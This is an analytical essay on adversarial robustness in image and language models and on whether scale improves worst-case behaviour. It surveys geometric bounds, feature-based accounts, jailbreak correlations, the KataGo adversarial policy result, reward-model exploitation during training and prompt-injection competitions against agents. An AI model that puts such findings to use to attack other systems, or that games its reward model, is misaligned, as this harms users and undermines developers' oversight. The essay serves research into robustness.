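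Suppose a classifier gets a picture right, and the nearest region with a wrong label begins at a flat boundary an $\ell_2$ distance $r$ away. An attacker can cross the boundary by moving the picture straight towards it by $r$. Gaussian noise instead changes each of the picture's $d$ values independently by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can cause an error, and that part is a single random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $d$ is. The share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is therefore

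$$p = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$$

The noise as a whole has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. A 224 by 224 picture has 150,528 values, so the noise is about $388\sigma$ long:

| Errors in noise | Distance to the boundary | Share of the noise's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72σ | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75σ | 1.2% |

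Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand only doubles the distance.

These distances are tiny compared with the usual attack budgets. If the direction to the boundary is spread across the pixel values as a random direction would be, an attacker can reach the boundary by changing each value by about $r/310$. With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is plainly visible, an error rate of 1% puts the boundary 0.19/255 away in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and an error rate of one in a million puts it 0.39/255 away. For the boundary to be 4/255 away, the classifier would have to misclassify fewer than one noisy copy in $10^{500}$.

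The same formula gives a prediction about scale. For small $p$, $r$ is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}$. If the error rate falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, so that $p = cN^{-a}$, then

$$r \approx \sigma\sqrt{2a\ln N - 2\ln c}$$

The distance to the boundary grows only as the square root of the logarithm of model size. For example, if each tenfold increase in parameters halves the error rate in noise, starting from 1%, a model a million times larger makes 1/64 as many errors, but its boundary is only 55% further away.

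This derivation assumes that the boundary is flat over the whole region the noise reaches and that the noise does not change the correct answer. The error rate $p$ is an average over noisy copies of one picture at a fixed noise level, which differs from the ordinary error rate on new photographs. The power law is also an assumption. Researchers have fitted such laws to the loss of language models on ordinary text, but image models may not follow one in noise.

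### The isoperimetric bound

A curved boundary might seem able to keep errors further away at the same error rate. For noisy pictures it can't, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical result about how quickly a set grows when it takes in everything within a distance $t$ of it. If $E$ is the set of errors and contains a share $p$ of the noisy copies, then

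$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{dist}(x, E) \le t\big) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + t/\sigma\big)$$

where $x$ is a random noisy copy. With $p = 1\%$, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $2.33\sigma$ of an error, and at least 99% lie within $4.65\sigma$. A flat boundary gives exactly these values, and every other shape puts the errors at least as close. The result holds for any classifier, whatever its size or training.

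It does not directly establish how close the clean picture is to an error, however. A classifier could be right everywhere inside a huge sphere around the clean picture and wrong everywhere outside it. If 1% of noisy copies fall outside, the sphere's radius is about $390\sigma$, so the clean picture is very far from any error. But half of the noisy copies lie within about $1.6\sigma$ of the sphere's surface, closer than they would be to a flat boundary with the same error rate. The distance from a clean picture to the nearest error therefore depends on the boundary's shape, which researchers have to measure.

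### How flat real boundaries are

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) tests classifiers against an attacker restricted to $m$ random directions out of $d$. If the decision boundary is flat, the smallest successful change should be $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as when the attacker can use every direction. An attacker with 1% of the directions would need a change ten times as large, which may still be hard to see.

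The experiments covered four networks, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures for each network. On average, the smallest successful change was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted size, even when the change was limited to 1% of the directions. The networks are small by current standards, and treating the boundary as flat is only an approximation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show slices through a deep network's boundary that are nearly flat in some directions and highly curved in others.

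Ford and colleagues tested the formula for $p$. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which a network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the median distances over groups of 50 pictures were mostly close to the predicted $2.33\sigma$. When they started the search from noisy copies instead, the distances in all five networks were close to the isoperimetric limit.

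The flat-boundary approximation can be less accurate for single pictures. Under noise with $\sigma = 0.08$, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest image with that label would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If that boundary were also flat, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri".

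### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Benchmarks measure errors on new pictures, not on noisy copies of one picture. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses an invented dataset, simple enough for proofs, to connect these errors to adversarial examples. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it is on.

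"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a classifier gets a share $p$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $-\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{d}$. In 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. The closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

One network trained by Gilmer and colleagues made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a gradient search found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. They then trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and in all of them the average distance to an error was close to the limit for their error rate. The largest design, with eight layers and 29 million parameters, showed nearly the same relation between error rate and distance as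 a network with a single hidden layer and about half a million parameters.

That smaller network shows exactly how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. On the inner sphere, the values $z_i^2$ add up to 1, and in a random point no single one of them is large. The sum is therefore close to the average of the $\alpha_i$, and the answer is right even if many individual $\alpha_i$ are wrong. An attacker can move the point towards an axis whose $\alpha_i$ is greater than 1, which random points almost never do by accident. After training on a million points, more than half of the $\alpha_i$ were outside the safe range, although the estimated error rate was no more than one in a hundred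 billion.

Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and trained it further. The average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the training loss, so training can push individual $\alpha_i$ out of the safe range.

In this case, training on 50 million points brought all the $\alpha_i$ into the safe range, and the adversarial examples disappeared. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that needs only a modest amount of data to classify the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack. Both results are consistent with the bound, which limits the distance to an error only if errors exist. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) contains a related theorem for classifiers on a sphere, which also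 holds for any shape of decision boundary.

### Natural images and adversarial training

The link between ordinary error and distance is weaker for photographs because they are not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A flat boundary across a direction of large variation can put 1% of the digits on the wrong side and be 6.59 away from the average digit. A boundary across a direction of small variation can cause a hundredth as many errors (0.01%) and yet be almost 80 times closer (0.084).

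An ordinary network trained on MNIST had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to adversarial examples of 1.3. Geometry alone would have allowed about five times that distance at a similar error rate. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the sphere result as a warning about high-dimensional geometry, not as proof that image classifiers can't be robust.

Adversarial errors also occur in different places from ordinary ones. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data and a known correct label for every possible picture. Ordinary errors lay mostly near the true border between classes, on pictures that people also find hard, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. When they limited attacks to pictures the task could generate, 90% of the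 adversarial errors disappeared. So on this task, most adversarial pictures lay in regions the training data did not cover, and more data of the same kind would not cover them either. With the spheres, by contrast, the errors lay among the ordinary inputs.

Adversarial training is the clearest evidence that the flat-boundary relation doesn't always hold. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a larger distance to the boundary than its errors in noise predicted. When the distance was measured from the noisy copies themselves, most of the gain came with a lower error rate in noise, as the inequality requires. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations without doing any better in noise. So the square-root-of-a-logarithm prediction applies, at best, to models trained in the ordinary way. Even for those models, none of these studies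 measured the distance across a wide range of sizes.

### The inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start with random noise and change the image step by step to raise the probability, stopping once it passes 0.9. The resulting images usually still look like noise.

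They then measure how many dimensions the samples fill. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the first measure equals 20. A second measure uses each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound when the true dimension is high.

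For an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 95% ordinary accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, it was about 10, and the second measure gave a dimension of about 20. For an ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs.

CLIP gave similar results despite being trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Salvatore and colleagues collected images that CLIP scored at least 0.6 for similarity to a caption. The participation ratio was about 2,650 for small images and over 135,000 for full-size ones. A caption of random letters gave the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". The 0.6 threshold is unusually strict. Real photographs score only about 0.3 against simple captions, so most ordinary photographs of bedrooms would fall outside CLIP's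 "bedroom" set.

The participation ratio depends on where the search begins, so it needs careful interpretation as a measure of dimension. Strictly, every such set has full dimension, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 0.9. The search starts from random noise, so samples that change only a little keep the noise's variation in every direction. The formula would give roughly 3,063 for a million images of pure noise, about the number of samples used here. The network's value of 3,060 therefore mainly shows that almost any noise image is very close to an image the network confidently classifies as a cat. This is striking, but it nearly restates the vulnerability that the dimension is supposed to explain.

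To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model in which the confident set is an ellipsoid with $k$ dimensions inside a space of $D$. Its centre and the starting image are both random. Along each direction that the ellipsoid doesn't extend in, the two differ by an average squared distance of 1/6, so the expected squared distance is about

$$\frac{D-k}{6} + \max\!\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{k}{6}} - R\right)^{2}$$

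where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With 3,072 dimensions in total, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one of full dimension. The toy model reproduces the direction of the trend but not the closeness of real adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the largest change within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 has a length of only 1.7.

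They also tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and the lower the dimension, the further the search had to move from its starting image. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, over twenty times that of photographs. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, the samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

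Salvatore and colleagues propose that high dimension causes adversarial examples, and that removing them requires first reducing the dimension. The correlation between dimension and distance doesn't establish this. The robust networks were trained on attacked pictures, and that training could have raised robustness and lowered the dimension independently. Part of the correlation also comes from the sampling, because a search that moves further from the noise keeps less of the noise's variation. The relation within the range is also loose. A network with 43% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, hardly below that of the undefended network. A stronger test would be to train networks directly for a lower dimension and check whether they become harder to fool.

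If the hypothesis is right, scale will help only as far as it shrinks these sets. CLIP's results suggest that training on hundreds of millions of images doesn't shrink them much, though the study did not compare models of different sizes within a family.

### Predictive but fragile features

The geometric accounts treat adversarial directions as places where a classifier is simply wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these directions carry real information about the label. They consider two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and define a feature as any function $g$ that turns a picture into a number. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an attack:

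$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Many features could meet the first condition and fail the second. Ordinary training rewards a model for using them, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training picture so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures got 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. In a harder version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible objects would consistently give wrong answers on the test pictures. The new network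 still got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The small changes must have contained patterns that real pictures of the new class share.

This also explains why attacks on one model often fool another, because both have learned the same fragile patterns from similar data. The network designs, out of five, that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with attacks computed on the original network.

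An invented example shows what the account implies for larger models. Suppose a model adds up $k$ independent features, each with a mean of $0.03$ in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 1. Its accuracy is $\Phi(0.03\sqrt{k})$. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label reverses all of their means, so accuracy becomes $\Phi(-0.03\sqrt{k})$:

| Features used | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
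|---|---|---|
| 400 | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| 2,500 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A model that can use more weak features makes fewer errors on average, but a shift of 0.03 per feature still brings a typical picture to the boundary at every model size. If larger models gain accuracy in this way, scaling will not make them adversarially robust. Training data in which the fragile patterns stop predicting the label could change this. Very varied datasets, which help with natural shifts, may have this effect to some extent, but Ilyas and colleagues did not test that.

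One experiment removed most of the fragile features from a dataset by altering its pictures to match only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the altered pictures gave a network some robustness, but much less than adversarial training does. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment for *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Their analysis suggests that the network had learned new fragile features from the supposedly robust pictures.

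Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples could have other causes, and Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common these are. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points. A perturbation that changes real features of the data should also affect the copies, while one that exploits an accidental flaw in a single network should barely affect them. At a perturbation budget of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network barely affected the copies. At the standard budget of 8/255, only 0.2% did. Fragile features therefore seem to account for nearly all attacks at the standard budget, while accidental flaws matter more for the smallest perturbations.

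Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for parameters whose loss changes little under small adjustments, made the accidental flaws rarer but did not make the features themselves harder to manipulate. Manipulating them still took an average change of about 3/255, compared with 13/255 in an adversarially trained network. All of this assumes that separately trained copies learn the same features, and the experiments did not vary model size.

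### The parameters needed for a smooth fit

The most optimistic theory about scale comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They ask how many parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most the output can change per unit change in the input. If the correct answer for an image leads by $s$ in the output, no perturbation shorter than $s/L$ can change the answer.

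For $n$ training examples with $d$ dimensions and a model with $N$ parameters, they prove that fitting the labels more closely than their random noise would allow requires, up to constants and logarithms,

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}}$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data, but fitting them with a small, fixed $L$ takes about $nd$ parameters. The proof uses the same geometry as the noise bound. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on most inputs, so the chance that a given function matches $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $N$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{N}$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

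Bubeck and Sellke compared their theorem with results from Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST networks. The networks' robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Applying the theorem gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters, if the digits have an effective dimension of 15 to 150. A similar estimate for ImageNet is 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the robustly trained ImageNet networks of the time had. They suggested that good robust models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small. They called these estimates highly speculative, chiefly because nobody knows the right effective dimension.

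The theorem doesn't predict robustness for ViT-22B, even though the model's 22 billion parameters fall within that range. The required number of parameters grows with the training data, and ViT-22B was trained on about 4 billion images. With the same effective dimension as in the ImageNet estimate, a smooth fit would need roughly 3 to 30 trillion parameters. If developers increase data and parameters in the same proportion, $n/N$ stays constant and the bound doesn't improve. A model trained for only a few passes over a huge dataset may also never fit its labels closely enough for the theorem to apply.

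The theorem makes size necessary for smoothness but not sufficient. A large model can be smooth, but ordinary training doesn't specifically encourage smoothness. This fits the finding that size helps more clearly when models are trained against attacks. A large $L$ doesn't guarantee adversarial examples, since the function may be steep only in a few places far from any real picture.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for data without the assumed geometry, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the result from numerical outputs to classifiers and again finds that a stable fit needs many extra parameters. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists another extension, to the loss functions that classifiers commonly use.

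Direct measurements of smoothness are less informative. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) estimated the Lipschitz constants of networks with different numbers of parameters. The upper estimate did not meaningfully decrease with size, but it was too loose to determine whether the larger networks were smoother.

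## What the split does and does not show about average-case and worst-case properties

Larger models make fewer mistakes on natural pictures, yet attackers fool them almost every time unless the models trained against attacks. Some researchers take this as a general lesson about AI, using an argument with four steps:

1. Failure rates on naturally occurring inputs fall as models grow.
2. Robust accuracy stays near zero in models that did not train for it.
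3. The difference comes from the form of the two scores. One is a mean over inputs, and the other depends on the worst input an attacker can find.
4. We therefore shouldn't expect scale alone to deliver other worst-case properties.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI put forward a cautious version of this view. It raised the possibility that worst-case robustness "will continue to lag behind average-case capabilities", whereas safety researchers had often assumed that more capable systems would naturally become robust. FAR.AI's subjective guess was a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would be. "Solved" only meant that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

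*Safetywashing* (2024), which compares safety benchmarks with general capability, lists the distinction between "corner case" and average case among several dubious arguments, along with the opposite argument that a superintelligent AI would not fall for simple perturbations. It argues that arguments of this kind are poor predictors of measured results.

The claim about natural inputs holds on most benchmarks, although larger models can still do worse on identifiable kinds of question. The claim about attacks holds for undefended image models at standard budgets, though slow progress there could go undetected because of the floor effect. It is weaker for language models, some of which became harder to attack as they got larger. Of the three claims, the one about form is the most doubtful.

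### Whether the form of a score decides how it scales

Some scores don't improve with scale even though they are averages, so the split can't depend only on whether a score is an average or a worst case. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The usual measure of calibration error is an average, but *Safetywashing* found that it had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy for image models and 0.20 for chat models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, more capable chat models did worse. Average scores seem to improve with capability mainly when ability at the task limits them.

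Worst-case scores can also improve. Suppose an attacker may choose among $m$ alterations of each picture, and let $\bar p$ be the error rate averaged over all pictures and alterations. A picture counts as a worst-case error if at least one alteration causes a mistake. The share of such pictures can't be larger than the error rates for the individual alterations added together, so

$$\bar p \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; m\,\bar p$$

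With 20 alterations and an average error of 1%, the worst-case error lies between 1% and 20%. If the average error falls to 0.1%, the worst-case error can't exceed 2%. But an attacker with a budget of 4/255 has about $9^{150528}$ alterations to choose from, which makes the upper limit too loose to be useful. The gap between average and worst-case error therefore depends heavily on how many inputs the worst case covers.

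*Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) measured a worst case over small sets of natural images. Each set contained one frame from one of 1,109 videos and up to 20 neighbouring frames from within about a third of a second, and people checked that the frames looked alike. A classifier scored a point only if it classified every frame in the set correctly. Adversarial error is defined in the same way, except that the worst case is taken over all perturbations within a budget instead of a few natural frames.

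The 45 classifiers tested on two such sets of videos lost a median of 16 points on this one. Worst-frame accuracy still rose almost linearly with ordinary accuracy. Among networks fine-tuned on video frames, going from 50 layers to 152 raised ordinary accuracy from 80.8% to 84.8% and worst-frame accuracy from 65.7% to 70.2%. The margins of error overlap, so the exact gains are uncertain, but these results show no sign that worst-case accuracy stays flat while average accuracy improves. However, the gap between the two scores shrank only slightly, from 15.1 to 14.6 points.

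Taori and colleagues repeated the test with their 204 models. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on these videos, meaning they scored that much higher than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But their ordinary accuracy was low, and adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 8.5 points lower on the worst frame than the standard ResNet-50. Among the models trained on extra data, only EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness.

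### Rare groups and everyday edits

Worst-group accuracy is another score between a mean and a full worst case. It is the lowest average accuracy on any group of pictures, where a group might be one kind of animal in one kind of setting. It can fall while overall accuracy rises. Suppose 95% of pictures belong to a common group and 5% to a rare one. If accuracy rises from 90% to 96% on the common group and falls from 60% to 50% on the rare one, overall accuracy rises from 88.5% to 93.7%.

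There is little evidence on how scale affects this score. Taori and colleagues mention methods that train for the worst group, but in 2020 they knew of no ImageNet models trained that way. The closest substitute is Saxena and colleagues' comparison of question categories, in which larger models occasionally did worse than smaller ones.

Liu and colleagues measured how far everyday edits can move a model's output vector. For a picture $x$, let $P(x,k)$ be the picture after an edit with setting $k$, such as the strength of JPEG compression. They computed the radius of the smallest ball that contains the vectors for all settings:

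$$r(x) = \min_{c}\,\max_{k}\,\| f(P(x,k)) - c \|$$

At a radius of 0, the edit never changes the vector. Because every vector has length one, the radius can't exceed 1. The experiments used five evenly spaced settings for each of nine edits.

Larger CLIP models usually had a larger radius, meaning that the edits moved their vectors further. But the DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion parameters had a smaller radius than the one with 300 million, for every edit and dataset. The radius is a maximum in both families, so using a maximum can't by itself determine the effect of size. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining, since CLIP learned from pictures with text and DINOv2 from pictures alone.

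A larger radius doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, because a vector can move a long way without crossing a decision boundary. A model that represents finer differences between pictures may also react more to an edit. Liu and colleagues checked classification accuracy for only one model from each family, so their results don't show whether the larger CLIP models misclassified more edited pictures than the smaller ones.

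### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* measures something between average and worst-case performance for language models. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four. The questions in a family have the same logic but differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Each model answered every question six times. If it got question $j$ right $c_j$ times, the score for the family is

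$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

This score estimates the chance that 16 answers, four to each question, would all be right. One mistake in 24 answers lowers a family's score from 1 to 1/3.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 85.8% on this score. For five of the 18 models, the table compares the actual score with the score expected if the 16 tries were independent (single-try accuracy raised to the sixteenth power).

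| Model | Single try | 16 tries, if independent | 16 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The measured scores are much higher because a model's answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Failures on different questions in a family were only weakly related. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the 16 tries were about as hard as four independent ones, which would give a score of 91.5%.

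In these results, consistency improves quickly as single-try accuracy rises. From the weakest model to the best, single-try accuracy rose by 29 points and the score for 16 tries rose by 74. The results are sometimes read as evidence that models remain unreliable, which is fair for the weaker models. Larger tiers within each developer's range generally did better too, but there were exceptions, such as Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 85.8% while the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%. Tiers are only a rough guide to the number of parameters.

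The questions were also unusually hard for models, because each original question had to make at least one of five models from spring 2026 fail. Models would probably fail less often on ordinary questions of the same kinds. As with ImageNet-A, newer models may do well partly because they don't share the older models' particular weaknesses.

Progress looks slower for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability over two years had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures is consistency. If an agent succeeds on task $t$ in a share $\hat p_t$ of repeated runs, then its consistency over $T$ tasks is

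$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, although both have 50% accuracy. So accuracy can rise without any gain in consistency, for instance if an agent that used to fail a task every time now succeeds in half of its runs.

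Most of the reliability measures are averages, so their slow improvement is further evidence that whether a score measures the average or the worst case doesn't determine how it changes with scale. However, Rabanser and colleagues left the harm an agent causes when it breaks its rules out of their overall average. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

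### Random tries and directed search

In all of these tests, nobody searched for the inputs on which a particular model would fail. Someone who tries inputs at random also has to rely on luck. If each try has a probability $p$ of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Failure rate per try | At least one failure in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|
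| 1% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 10% |

A hundredfold fall in the failure rate cuts the attacker's chance of success from near certainty to one in ten. If scale lowers $p$, it therefore protects against random search, but only to a limited extent, because an attacker with a million tries would almost certainly succeed in all three cases. If each tenfold increase in parameters halved the failure rate, as in the earlier example about noise, going from 1% to 0.01% would also take a model more than four million times larger.

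The formula is exact for inputs drawn independently. When someone repeats the same input, the formula tends to overstate the risk, because some inputs fail nearly every time and others almost never do, as in *Humanity's First Exam*.

A directed search uses the model's gradient, or the results of earlier tries, to move towards a failure, so it doesn't depend on randomly drawing an event of probability $p$. Gilmer and colleagues used this kind of search to find errors in their two-sphere network that had not appeared in millions of random points.

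The number of steps a directed search needs can still depend on scale, as it did for the Pythia language models but not for Qwen2.5. Evaluators have to measure that number separately, since a low failure rate on ordinary inputs doesn't reveal it.

### Other explanations for the split

An attacker can choose from many inputs, which makes a worst case possible but doesn't explain why models fail on so many of them. One explanation is that the training data cover natural shifts but not attacks. Web collections contain plenty of sketches and blurred photographs but hardly any images computed to fool a network. If so, training models on attacks should make them more resistant, but mostly to the kinds of attack they were trained on. Adversarial training does raise robust accuracy far more than model size does. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that language-model agents trained on some kinds of attack remained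 vulnerable to kinds absent from their training.

However, large pretrained models also coped fairly well with LAION-C's distortions, which are rare online, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't reduce accuracy to zero. And adversarial training has to keep computing new attacks as the model changes, whereas a fixed set of examples is often enough to teach a model a new style of picture.

That points to a different explanation, which is that the attacker responds to the model. On this view, inputs that were hard for an old model should become easier as models improve, while attacks computed afresh for each model should stay effective. *Safetywashing* has the most direct evidence. It calculated how scores on several adversarial tests correlate with general capability, using ImageNet accuracy for image models and a combined benchmark score for chat models:

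| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, photographs an older network got wrong | 0.98 |
| Gradient attack on ImageNet pictures, budget 8/255 | −0.42 |
| ANLI, questions that fooled older language models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE, text altered to fool older language models | 0.66 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | −0.43 |
| Jailbreaks found with gradients | −0.28 |

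More capable models did better on the old hard examples but no better on gradient attacks or on jailbreaks, which are texts that get a chat model to answer requests it should refuse.

The image results fit the explanation well, but the negative correlation doesn't show that capable models are easier to fool. Undefended models score close to zero at this budget, so a few adversarially trained models in the sample would be enough to make the correlation negative, because their ordinary accuracy is lower.

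The language results fit less well, because people or programs prepared the jailbreaks in advance instead of computing them against each model compared. More capable models still did no better on them, possibly because whether a model refuses a request depends more on its safety training than on its ability. Image attacks built on other models can also succeed, as they did against Llama 3.2 Vision.

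Such shared weaknesses are easier to explain if models are sensitive to different changes than people are. Models trained on similar data would then rely on the same faint patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, so the same attack could fool them all. If this is right, models with more human-like perception should also be harder to fool, but Hoak and colleagues found little support for this in their comparison.

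Go is a useful test because its rules settle who has won. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a 2022 experiment in which FAR.AI researchers and others trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person. They used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and their program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The same strategy worked against two other Go programs. Letting KataGo examine more positions before each move made the attack harder, but the attack still worked when KataGo examined 10 million.

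The attacker's search for weaknesses seems to explain this result, perhaps together with gaps in training, since the attacker could steer the game towards positions that KataGo had rarely seen. Plain incompetence may also have contributed, because KataGo was known to misjudge positions that require careful counting. Perceptual disagreement can't explain the result. The experiment shows that excellent average play isn't sufficient for robustness, but it did not compare networks of different sizes, so it doesn't show that a larger network would have been equally easy to beat.

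None of the explanations accounts for all of the evidence, but they are compatible with one another. I think attacks succeed so reliably because they use a well-guided search over a vast range of inputs, and the models' training never penalised failure on such inputs.

### How far the argument extends

This suggests a narrower conclusion than the argument's, that scale alone is likely to be insufficient where something searches a large space for a model's failures and training has done little to prevent them. Many other worst-case properties don't meet those conditions. For example, an office might ask a model the same thousand routine questions each week and want no wrong answers. Nobody is searching for the model's mistakes, and a lower failure rate brings the office closer to its goal.

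The search can happen without a malicious person. Developers often train a model using a second, helper model, called a reward model, that scores its answers. Training then pushes the first model towards whatever scores highly, including answers that the reward model overrates. FAR.AI rated the risk of such exploitation as high for this kind of training. It rated the risk as low to medium for training that only imitates human examples, which creates much less pressure to find a helper model's errors. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they follow the amount of search rather than whether a property is average-case or worst-case.

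Direct evidence from outside image recognition is mixed. Two papers report on public competitions in which people tried to make language-model agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found little or no consistent relation between an agent's capability and its robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found a weak relation that could easily be due to chance, although the larger Claude models resisted attacks better than the smaller ones. It explains the weak relation by arguing that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability.

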